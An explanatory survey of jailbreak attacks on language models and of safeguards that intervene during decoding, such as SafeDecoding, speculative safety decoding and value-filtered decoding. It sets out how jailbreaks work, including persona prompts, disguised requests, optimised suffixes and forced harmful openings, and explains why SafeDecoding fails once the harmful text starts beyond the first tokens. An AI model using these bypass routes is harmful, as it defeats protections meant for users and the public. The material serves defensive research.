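# Safeguards that intervene while a language model is answering a jailbreak

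## How a language model writes, how a jailbreak works, and where a safeguard can step in

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Researchers call this further training safety alignment or safety training, and they call the model before it the base model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some safeguards against jailbreaks check the prompt, some check the finished answer, and some act while the model is still writing.

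### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and it repeats the same calculation for every one. The text so far, meaning the user's prompt plus whatever the model has already written, passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in a small model such as Llama-2-7B). At each layer the model represents the text as lists of numbers, called hidden states. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, treat the hidden state at the last token as a summary of everything that came before it. From the final layer the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

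```
probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)
```

T is a setting called temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the context and repeats the calculation. This process is called decoding. In ordinary decoding, a token stays in the context once it is added and affects every later choice.

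An invented example shows how much the first word can affect the chance of a harmful answer. Someone asks a chat model how to get into a neighbour's locked house. For simplicity, only two first tokens are possible, "Sorry" with a score of 5 and "Sure" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives them probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The model goes on to give instructions 90% of the time after "Sure" and 1% of the time after "Sorry". The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or a little over 5%. Raising the temperature to 2 gives "Sure" a probability of 18%, which increases the overall chance to about 17%. If the first word is fixed as "Sure", the chance is 90%.

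The numbers above are made up, but real models show the same pattern. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and fed both kinds of answer to two base models. They recorded the probability each model gave to each next token in the answer. That probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then stayed high, for both refusals and harmful answers. They call this tendency autoregressive consistency. In ordinary use, it keeps a model that has started writing a recipe writing that recipe to the end.

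### How jailbreaks get past a refusal

Kumari (2026), in the newspaper guide *Explained*, describes the main approaches to jailbreaking. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character not bound by the usual rules. Disguised wording hides the request behind code words, odd spellings or translation. Gradual conversations begin with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several exchanges; Microsoft researchers named one such technique Crescendo. An attacker can also attach a string of characters, often unreadable to a person, that a computer search has optimised. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known search of this kind, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient).

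Some of these approaches work much better than others on newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks on six models with 100 harmful goals. Each attack had a fixed number of attempts per goal, and a goal counted as reached if any attempt succeeded. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the well-known fixed personas reached only 0% or 1% of the goals, while the undisguised request reached 7% and 5%. Luo and Han suspect that developers have trained newer models against those personas. The best disguise attack reached 98% of the goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, but it had 36 attempts per goal, compared with five for the personas.

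The optimised strings relate most directly to the "Sure" example. The search for such a string usually aims to make an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible, rather than the harmful answer itself (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). The opening is an easier target to optimise, and the rest of the answer tends to follow.

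Researchers can also skip the search and write the first words of the answer themselves, either words of agreement or the beginning of a harmful reply, then let the model continue. This is a forced opening, which the literature mostly calls prefilling. It imitates a jailbreak that has already worked, so it isolates what the model does next. People can also use forced openings outside the lab. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own hardware controls the decoding, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the interface to Anthropic's Claude also let users supply the start of an answer.

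### Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues wanted to know where safety training takes effect within an answer. They compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions on HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

The refusals nearly all opened with the same few words. Llama's chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, a refusal to start from. The Llama base model answered harmfully in 68.6% of cases without it, but in only 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training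 can get good results by changing only the opening.

To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat model's probabilities with the base model's at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so past the opening, the safety-trained model assigned nearly the same probabilities to a harmful text as the model without safety training. Consistent with this, Llama's chat version continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

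Two 7-billion-parameter models are limited evidence for a general claim, but later work has tested more models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a forced opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in most of the models they tried, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it still refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also treats shallowness as a known property of current models, though it relies on Qi and colleagues for this claim. It also describes a training design that spreads the change over a whole passage of assessment before the model commits to an answer, so shallowness is a result of the usual training methods and can be avoided.

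Qi and colleagues attribute the early stop in those methods to the training examples. People who write example answers do not start with bomb-making steps and then refuse, so the training data contain no recoveries. A model that always opens with a refusal also never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it. Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason: when training raises the probability p of a given token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the remaining words a high probability, so the push is small. Their proof assumes that p comes close to 1 at late positions, but the averages they measured were around 0.5. They present these averages as support for a weaker version of the assumption. At 0.5, the push is weaker than at the start but still well above zero. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through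 The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also reports a training signal that fades at later positions.

One remedy, deeper training, teaches the model to refuse even after its answer has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues trained Llama's chat version on 256 artificial examples of this, mixed with harmless requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks using forced openings dropped to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The improvement against GCG was smaller, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training and found that the model continued harmfully in 3.8% of cases when its answer began with 25 harmful tokens, but in 18.4% when the same length of harmful text appeared partway through a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested longer forced openings and found that retrained models' refusal rate fell to around 40% after 500 tokens. On this evidence, deeper training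 helps a good deal, but it mostly shifts the weakness to longer harmful openings and to harmful text later in an answer.

These results are a reason to intervene during the answer. If the model's own probabilities do little to stop a harmful answer once it has begun, the correction has to come from somewhere else. The correction may not need to be large, since a few words of refusal were enough to keep even an untrained model's answers safe. The unfinished answer also contains evidence that the prompt lacked. Zhang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for harmless and harmful conversations. The two kinds were mixed together directly after the prompt and separated further into the answer, but only when the hidden state was read at a special marker token instead of at the last word written.

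### Before, during and after the answer

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards that leave the model's parameters unchanged, sorts them by when they act. A safeguard that acts before the answer inspects or rewrites the prompt. This saves computation because the model doesn't answer a blocked prompt, but the safeguard has only the prompt to go on, and many jailbreaks disguise the request. A safeguard that acts afterwards can check the whole answer, but either the user has to wait for the check or, if the words appear on screen as the model writes them, the user reads them before the check. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to separate guard models, which they say flag an answer only once it is complete.

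Intervening during the answer avoids both problems in principle. However, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that methods that steer the decoding or the hidden states need access to the model's probabilities or internal numbers. The company that runs a model has that access, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a customer who sends prompts to a commercial service generally does not. This may be why Luo and Han, who wanted advice that practitioners could easily apply, tested safeguards only on the prompt and the finished answer.

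The borders between safeguards that act before, during and after the answer are not entirely firm. GUARD-SLM, the system that Mia and colleagues built, makes its decision before the model has written a word, even though it reads hidden states, which sounds like work done during the answer. Mia and colleagues count SafeDecoding, which changes the choice of the first few tokens, among the safeguards that come after the answer, while Luo and Han count it among those that act during the answer. The distinction that matters here is whether a safeguard can still act once the answer has begun.

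Many of the systems that can do so include a detector, a part that scores the unfinished answer for harm, and a threshold, the score at which the safeguard acts. Others apply the same correction to every answer. Either way, the possible actions come down to five:

- Reweight the next tokens, so that safer ones become more probable before the software picks. SafeDecoding does this by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second version trained for safety. ROSE, one of the methods tested in *TERM* (2026), computes what the model would write under a deliberately bad instruction and suppresses it. Guiding the output during decoding, usually by changing token probabilities with an outside score, goes by the wider name of controlled text generation.
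- Insert a phrase into the unfinished answer and let the model continue from there. Such a phrase is a nudge, and a system called SafeNudge takes its name from it.
- Reconsider or discard what the model has written. A method called RAIN has the model evaluate its own text during decoding and rewind if the verdict is bad.
- Change the hidden states, typically by adding a direction, a fixed list of numbers that researchers have found to go with refusal or with safe answers. CAST adds one only when the hidden state of the prompt meets a set condition.
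- Stop the answer, and usually put a standard refusal in its place. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals as it writes and can interrupt the response.

### How researchers measure success and cost

The main measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts whose answer a judge labels harmful after the test. The judge can be a model or a person. If 40 of 100 attempts produce answers labelled harmful, the rate is 40%. Some papers instead report the defence success rate, which is one minus the attack success rate, or 60% in this example. Both rates depend on the judge, the number of attempts and the length of the answers, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

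The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or answers that the safeguard acts on. A safeguard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but a false positive rate of 100%, so the attack success rate means little on its own.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which makes it a rough measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has higher perplexity than fluent prose. Early safeguards therefore filtered out prompts with high perplexity, but Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that rely on unreadable strings. Perplexity can also show whether a safeguard has garbled the model's answers, but it doesn't measure harm, since dangerous instructions can be fluent.

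Four test sets recur. AdvBench, released with GCG, contains harmful instructions and a separate list of harmful strings. Its source paper gives a round 500 of each, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a full set of 520 instructions in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. Luo and Han mention that later researchers found duplicate entries. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and a fixed procedure for testing and judging.

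The other two test sets measure whether a safeguard makes the model less useful to ordinary users. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, with the standing instructions its developers first gave it, refused 38% of the safe questions outright. IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as to write more than 400 words or to avoid commas. If the model scores lower on IFEval with the safeguard on than with it off, the safeguard has made it worse at following instructions.

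## SafeDecoding: making refusals more likely in the first words

When a jailbreak works, most of the probability for the first token goes to a word such as "Sure". In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a GCG attack on the chat model Vicuna-7B. "Sure" dominated, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" (the start of "As an AI") were still among the top-ranked tokens. These tokens could have started a refusal, but ordinary decoding passed over them. The safeguard they built on this observation, also called SafeDecoding, raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of agreeable openings, but only for the first two tokens of the answer.

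SafeDecoding applies the same correction to every prompt, without a detector or a threshold, so it is usable only if the correction has little effect when the prompt is harmless.

### Training a second model that refuses more readily

SafeDecoding needs a way to identify which tokens to make more likely. Xu and colleagues use a second model, which they call the expert, for this. It is a copy of the original with a little extra training in refusing. To build the training set, they wrote 36 harmful requests covering 18 categories and had the original model answer each one twice. They kept only the answers that GPT-4 classified as explicit refusals, so the set had at most 72 examples. The extra training took less than a minute per model and adjusted a small add-on, leaving the original parameters unchanged.

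SafeDecoding uses the model's own refusals instead of a public collection because training on other people's wording shifts a model's preferences for its first tokens. The method relies on the two models ranking similar tokens highly. If their top-ranked tokens have little overlap, the ones they share may be ungrammatical or meaningless in context.

The expert can't replace the original model. Vicuna's expert tended to refuse harmless requests too, so it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, which rates from 1 to 10 how well a model follows instructions. Vicuna itself scored 6.70.

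### Combining the two models

For each of the first two tokens, both models rank the possible next tokens given the same text. The software takes the top k tokens from each list and increases k until the lists share at least c tokens (c was 5 in the main tests). Only a shared token can be chosen. This should help ordinary users, since a refusal word that the original model ranks very low is unlikely to be shared.

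Each shared token then gets a new value:

```
P = p + α(p′ − p)
```

Here p is the original model's probability for the token, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula gives p when α is 0 and p′ when α is 1, and it exaggerates the difference between the two when α is above 1. The last step rescales the values so that they add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with two shared tokens:

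| First token | p | p′ | P at α = 0.8 | Renormalised | P at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | −1.30 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 2.00 |

At α = 0.8, "Sure" drops by 0.8 × 0.70, from 0.80 to 0.24, and "Sorry" rises by 0.8 × 0.65, from 0.05 to 0.57. Dividing both values by their sum, 0.81, gives about 0.30 for "Sure" and 0.70 for "Sorry", so the refusal is now the more likely opening.

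Xu and colleagues actually set α to 3, which makes the value for "Sure" negative. This happens to any token with p′ below p once α exceeds p/(p − p′), which is about 1.14 for "Sure". Dividing by the sum would then give invalid probabilities of −1.86 for "Sure" and 2.86 for "Sorry". Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the values. Setting negative values to zero would make "Sorry" certain here. Putting the values through the exponential formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities would give "Sorry" about 96%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) give this step as an example in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*.

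The choice makes no difference under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the token with the highest value. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main tests, and it selects "Sorry" at any α above about 0.56. The choice does matter if the software draws tokens at random. They found that random drawing allowed some attacks to succeed again, because "Sure" can still be drawn after its probability is lowered.

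A large α can also make a refusal the top choice even when the expert favours "Sure". At α = 3, the formula becomes 3p′ − 2p. Suppose the attack partly works on the expert, which gives "Sure" 0.55 and "Sorry" 0.35, while the original's probabilities stay at 0.80 and 0.05. The formula then gives "Sure" 0.05 and "Sorry" 0.95. This may be why SafeDecoding did better than the expert alone in some tests. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on 18% of requests with Vicuna's expert alone and 4% with SafeDecoding. The same arithmetic can make the model refuse a harmless question if the expert is only slightly more likely than the original to refuse it. It can also backfire on a harmful question, because the formula lowers the value of a refusal wherever the expert gives it less probability than the original does.

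After two tokens, the original model generates the rest of the answer alone, using ordinary decoding. Xu and colleagues expected that correcting every token would make the answers too cautious and slow the model down. They also expected an opening refusal to continue through the rest of the answer, as an agreeable opening does.

### The original tests

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models of about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin. Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, so they had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect any training examples. They used six attacks: GCG; PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; DeepInception, which puts the request inside nested stories; SAP30, a set of partly machine-written attack prompts; and a collection of jailbreak templates from the web.

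With SafeDecoding, the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 4% for GCG, from 88% to 0% for AutoDAN, from 88% to 4% for PAIR and from 100% to 0% for DeepInception. Llama-2 resisted most of the attacks even without the defense, and GCG's success rate on it fell from 32% to 0%. Dolphin improved much less. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 64%, DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the model still answered 66% of the AdvBench requests made without a jailbreak.

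These rates come from a judge that counts any answer containing a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", as safe. This is an awkward test for a safeguard that works by putting refusal words at the start. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in 31 of 250 answers the model refused and then went along with the request. In one, Guanaco apologised for being unable to write the nested story that DeepInception asked for, then offered an overview of how its characters might plan an assassination. By the phrase count, DeepInception succeeded against the protected Guanaco only 2% of the time. GPT-4 rated the same answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average was 2.54, which is lower than the 4.34 without the safeguard but still far from harmless.

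The Vicuna results don't have this problem. GPT-4's average harm rating under GCG fell from 4.7 to 1.12, close to the minimum. SafeDecoding still worked on Vicuna when Wang and colleagues later repeated several of the tests with another language model, Qwen-max, as the judge. They measured a fall from 86% to 0% for GCG and from 80% to 4% for PAIR.

### What it costs ordinary users

SafeDecoding adds little time because the expert runs for only two tokens. Xu and colleagues found that generation time per token rose by 3% on Llama-2 and 7% on Vicuna. Most general measures of quality also changed little. For example, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama-2.

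Those tests contain mostly ordinary requests, which are unlikely to trigger refusals from an expert model trained to refuse harmful ones. XSTest is harder because its safe questions sound unsafe. On Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding raised the share of wrongly refused questions from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model judged the responses, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when they counted refusal phrases instead. The gap suggests that many responses opened with something like an apology and then answered the question.

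SafeDecoding's effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varies between models. Wang and colleagues found that the score fell from 24.6% to 15.5% on Vicuna, but only from 15.9% to 14.6% on Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues found that it fell from 49% to 42% on Mistral-7B and rose from 81% to 87% on Qwen2.5-7B. Neither group explains why changing two tokens should affect the scores so much, or in different directions.

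### The 2026 retest

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeDecoding in January 2026 as a comparison for their own safeguard, SafeProbing, and it performed far worse than in the original tests. They used all 520 AdvBench instructions and seven attacks, and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful text. Averaged over the attacks, the defence success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 32.7% with SafeDecoding and 31.0% with no safeguard. On Mistral-7B, it was 19.3% with SafeDecoding and 12.3% with no safeguard.

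One attack, IFSJ, pulls the Qwen average down. It fills the prompt with examples of a model complying and inserts the formatting marker that opens the model's own turn. SafeDecoding lowered Qwen's rate of resisting it from 93.8% to 67.5%. The expert may have been less inclined to refuse these prompts than the original model, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this. Without IFSJ, the average would have risen from 20.5% to 26.9%, which is still a small gain.

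Newer attacks explain part of the difference. ReNeLLM, for example, hides the request inside another task. In one of its prompts, the user asks for help adding detail to a table headed with a request for a tutorial on hacking databases. Qwen's answer began by agreeing to improve the table, and an expert trained to refuse plainly harmful requests may not favour a refusal over that opening. Qwen's defence success against ReNeLLM was practically the same without SafeDecoding (20.4%) as with it (19.8%).

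But AutoDAN and PAIR were in the original tests too, and SafeDecoding improved defence success against them by only 5 to 11 percentage points. PAIR appears in all three sets of tests, which makes it the best case for comparison. The table gives attack success rates, with Zhao and colleagues' figures converted from defence success rates:

| Tested by | Model | Requests | Judge | Without SafeDecoding | With SafeDecoding |
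|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 50 | Refusal phrases | 88% | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 50 | Qwen-max | 80% | 4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 520 | Llama Guard 3 | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 520 | Llama Guard 3 | 67.1% | 61.0% |

The switch from refusal phrases to a model as judge is probably not the main reason, since Wang and colleagues made the same switch and still got 4%. The PAIR prompts in the retest were not unusually strong either. Zhao and colleagues generated them against Vicuna to save computation and then reused them on the other two models.

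The remaining possible explanation is the models and their experts. Xu and colleagues had published no expert for Qwen or Mistral, so Zhao and colleagues trained both with the official scripts and default settings. This seems to have gone badly on Mistral, which answered plain AdvBench requests safely 44.4% of the time without SafeDecoding and 63.3% with it. ICD, which simply places an example of a refusal in the prompt, raised the figure to 100%. An expert trained for refusals should handle undisguised requests, and in the original tests it mostly did, with Falcon's attack success rate on them falling from 80% to 18%. The training may need adjusting for each model, in which case the retest understates what SafeDecoding can do. That need would still be a weakness, because anyone applying the method to a new model would face the same problem. Zhao and colleagues also had little incentive to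 tune a competing method, though nothing suggests that they deliberately weakened it.

SafeDecoding is also limited by acting only at the start of an answer, even on models where the expert works well. Wang and colleagues gave Vicuna the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, so that SafeDecoding could act only after them. The attack success rate was 68% without the safeguard and 65% with it. With 20 tokens it was 69% either way, and on Llama-2-7B the safeguard made no real difference at any length. One likely reason is that the expert was trained only on examples that refuse from the first word, so it has not learned to stop partway through an answer. If it continues a harmful text much as the original model would, p′ − p is close to zero and the formula changes little. Running SafeDecoding for longer would not fix this without a different expert.

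### Correcting the whole answer with a smaller expert

The idea of contrasting two models' probabilities is older than SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues trace it to work on controlled text generation such as DExperts (2021), which steers a model with an expert and an "anti-expert", and to proxy tuning (2024), which uses small models to get some of the effect of retraining a large one. Research in this area has mostly aimed to make text less toxic or more positive, not to resist jailbreaks.

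Wang and colleagues' own method, SSD, uses a different expert and keeps it active for the whole answer. The expert is TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they trained to recover from harmful openings. Running a second model for every token would normally be slow, so SSD uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes less time than having the large model write them one by one.

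Simply putting TinyLlama into the SafeDecoding formula worked badly. With a large α, Llama-2-13B got much worse at mathematics, because TinyLlama is a far weaker model. With a small α, it went on answering harmful requests. SSD therefore switches between two modes according to how well the models agree:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at each position.
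2. The software combines the two sets of probabilities with the SafeDecoding formula and picks a token. It accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from its pick.
3. After every seven tokens, it works out the share that TinyLlama had drafted correctly. Wang and colleagues found that this share was clearly higher for mathematics problems than for harmful requests, especially early in the answer.
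4. While agreement is high, the software chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, with a low α (0.3 for the Llama-2 models). If none of the large model's top few choices is on the shared list, it uses the large model's list alone.
5. When agreement is low, it chooses from the combined lists of both models, with a higher α (0.8). A refusal can then win even if the large model ranks it far down.

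With 10 harmful tokens already in place, SSD reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 11% on Vicuna and from 33% to 4% on Llama-2-7B. With 40 tokens, the rates with SSD were 15% and 10%. On Llama-2-7B, it wrongly refused 20.8% of the safe XSTest questions, barely more than the 20.0% refused without a safeguard. But it was weaker than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna, where PAIR still succeeded 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. Mathematics scores also fell, from 32.3% to 26.5% on Llama-2-13B, the largest model they tested.

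SSD took between 8% and 29% less time per token than the large model without a safeguard. That baseline appears to be ordinary decoding, so a company that already uses speculative decoding shouldn't expect the same speedup. *SafeSpec* (2026) makes the related objection that many safeguards that act during decoding disturb the match between the drafting and checking models, or add so much computation that the speed gain disappears.

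Other methods do without a second model. ROSE, which uses a deliberately bad instruction, gets both sets of probabilities from the same model. Self-CD also uses a single model. According to *TERM*, it compares the model's output with and without an emphasis on safety in the prompt, to reduce needless refusals. Both methods have to run the model twice for each token because they compare two prompts. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise SafeDecoding and its successors for the resources needed to train extra safety models. The criticism fits methods that train a separate scoring model better than it fits SafeDecoding, whose expert took under a minute to train.

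An attacker who knows that a safeguard covers only the opening of an answer can try to delay the harmful part. Xu and colleagues suggested randomly varying α and the number of corrected tokens to counter attacks tailored to SafeDecoding, but none of the six attacks they tested was of this kind. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for a different system, which corrects the first 12 tokens when a loosely checked draft model would otherwise misdirect the answer. The 200 attacks hid instructions in the material given to the model and had it repeat the user's question first, to use up the corrected tokens. The defence reportedly held. However, it works by restoring the opening that the large model would have written, so it doesn't help if the jailbreak also works on the large model. For SafeDecoding, the closest test is ReNeLLM, an attack whose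 answers can begin with an innocent-looking task. SafeDecoding made no difference against it on Qwen and raised the defence success rate on Mistral from 0.8% to 14.6%.

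## Value-filtered decoding: removing next words that lead to unsafe answers

Value-filtered decoding checks every token of an answer, whereas SafeDecoding corrects only the first two. Before adding a token, the software estimates how likely the finished answer is to be safe if it includes that token, and discards the token if the estimate is too low. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues introduced the method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (May 2026), mainly to limit how often a safeguard changes answers that would have been safe anyway.

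### Judging a token by where it leads

The idea comes from controlled text generation. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted a model's text to have a chosen property, such as formality, without retraining the model. Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

```
new probability of a token  ∝  (model's probability of the token)
                               × (chance that the finished text has the property, given that token)
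```

The sign ∝ means that the software then rescales the values to add up to 1. A small classifier supplies the second factor. Yang and Klein trained it on the beginnings of texts, each labelled by how the whole text turned out, so it predicts how a text will turn out instead of rating the words so far. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete Shakespeare's closing couplets with the right metre and rhyme and a finished sentence. It never succeeded alone, but did 44% of the time with the classifier's help. In one couplet, it wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, so "clear" fell on the tenth and rhymed with "fear". Yang and Klein warned that the method can't fully guarantee the desired property, because the classifier is approximate and they scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

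Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) instead trained a small language model to write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. Comparing each token's probability in the two modes scores the whole vocabulary at once. Using these scores to guide a larger GPT-2 model raised its time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. They also removed tokens with low scores, but always kept enough to make up a set share of the probability, so the model always had tokens to choose from.

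In *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) relied on rejection alone. Their system, LLMSafeGuard, rejects continuations that closely resemble a collection of bad examples. It checks more often when the text is close to those examples, and goes back to an earlier point if every candidate fails. On prompts likely to draw toxic text from GPT-2, LLMSafeGuard lowered the average toxicity score from 0.79 to 0.12 and raised perplexity from 5.6 to 7.9. With GeDi, toxicity was 0.39 and perplexity was 29.0. Dong and colleagues also tested LLMSafeGuard on copyrighted books, but not on jailbreaks. Checking for similarity would probably work less well on jailbreaks, because a refusal to explain bomb-making also resembles text about bombs.

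### Reweighting, adding or banning

Einbinder and colleagues call the quantity they need the value, V:

```
V(text so far) = probability that the answer turns out safe if the model finishes it alone
```

An answer is safe here if a judge would label the complete text safe. V also depends on the prompt, and before the first token V equals p, the overall chance that the prompt gets a safe answer.

In the invented example of the neighbour's locked house, V is 0.10 after "Sure" and 0.99 after "Sorry". Suppose a jailbreak raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.95 and lowers that of "Sorry" to 0.05. Then p is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.14.

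The most common way to use V to correct these probabilities is to multiply each one by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the correction. *Immune* (2024) uses this kind of reweighting to defend models that accept images as well as text against jailbreaks. Value-filtered decoding instead bans every token with V below a threshold c and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Of all the ways to exclude those tokens, this one stays closest to the model's original probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

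| Rule | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Multiply by V, as in FUDGE | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Multiply by exp(λV), λ = 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Multiply by exp(λV), λ = 10 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Ban tokens with V below 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ban tokens with V below 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The rules also differ on harmless requests. Suppose two equally likely tokens have values of 0.99 and 0.95. The exponential rule with λ = 10 changes their probabilities from 50% each to 60% and 40%, although either token would almost certainly lead to a safe answer. The filter leaves them at 50%. But when c is 0.2, the filter also treats tokens with values of 0.21 and 0.99 alike, which is a weakness.

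A third rule, ARGS, adds the score instead of multiplying by it:

```
score of a token = (model's output for the token) + w × (reward for the text including the token)
```

The software then picks the highest-scoring token among the model's top candidates. If the reward is V and the model's output is its probability, "Sorry" scores highest once w is above about 1.01. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (*ARGS*, 2024) used a reward model trained to compare complete responses, so its score for a half-written answer isn't a value in the sense above. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average reward rose by 19.56%, measured by the same reward model that had guided the text. The average reward fell again when w was too large, and they suspect this happened because a high weight favours short-term rewards.

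Einbinder and colleagues add the reward to the token's probability, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes ARGS as adding it to the model's raw score. The difference matters when the software draws tokens at random. The standard formula exponentiates the raw score, so adding w × V to it has the same effect as multiplying the probability by exp(wV). In that case the additive rule is the same as the exponential one, except that it considers only the top candidates.

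### What exact values would guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues first prove that the filter can't make answers less safe on average. For every prompt:

```
chance of a safe answer with the filter  ≥  chance of a safe answer without it
```

This assumes that the software knows V exactly and that at least one allowed token remains at every step. The value before a token is the average of the values after it, weighted by the model's probabilities. Removing tokens with values below c can only raise that average. The proof applies this argument from the last token back to the first.

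If V is exact, their definitions imply that every answer finished under the filter would be safe, which is a stronger result than the inequality. This is because a complete answer has a V of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, and the filter bans any token that would take V to 0. With exact values, the FUDGE rule would also produce only safe answers, because multiplying by V at each step removes the unsafe answers and keeps the safe ones in the model's original proportions. Any practical advantage of the filter therefore has to come from how it behaves when V is only estimated.

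The second result concerns unnecessary changes. The filter disturbs a safe answer if it would have banned one of the answer's tokens. The limit is:

```
share of safe answers disturbed  ≤  c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p over safe answers
```

At c = 0.2, the first factor is 0.25. If every prompt had p = 0.9, the limit would be 0.25 × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.8%. At p = 0.5, it would be 25%. At p = 0.1, the formula gives 225%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. For a single prompt, the limit is informative only when p is greater than c.

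The proof tracks how strongly the text so far points to an unsafe ending:

1. Define S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p). It starts at 1, because V starts at p. By Bayes' rule, S equals the probability of the text so far among the model's unsafe answers, divided by its probability among the safe ones.
2. Consider only answers that end safely. Among these, the expected value of S after the next token equals its current value. A process with this property is a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.
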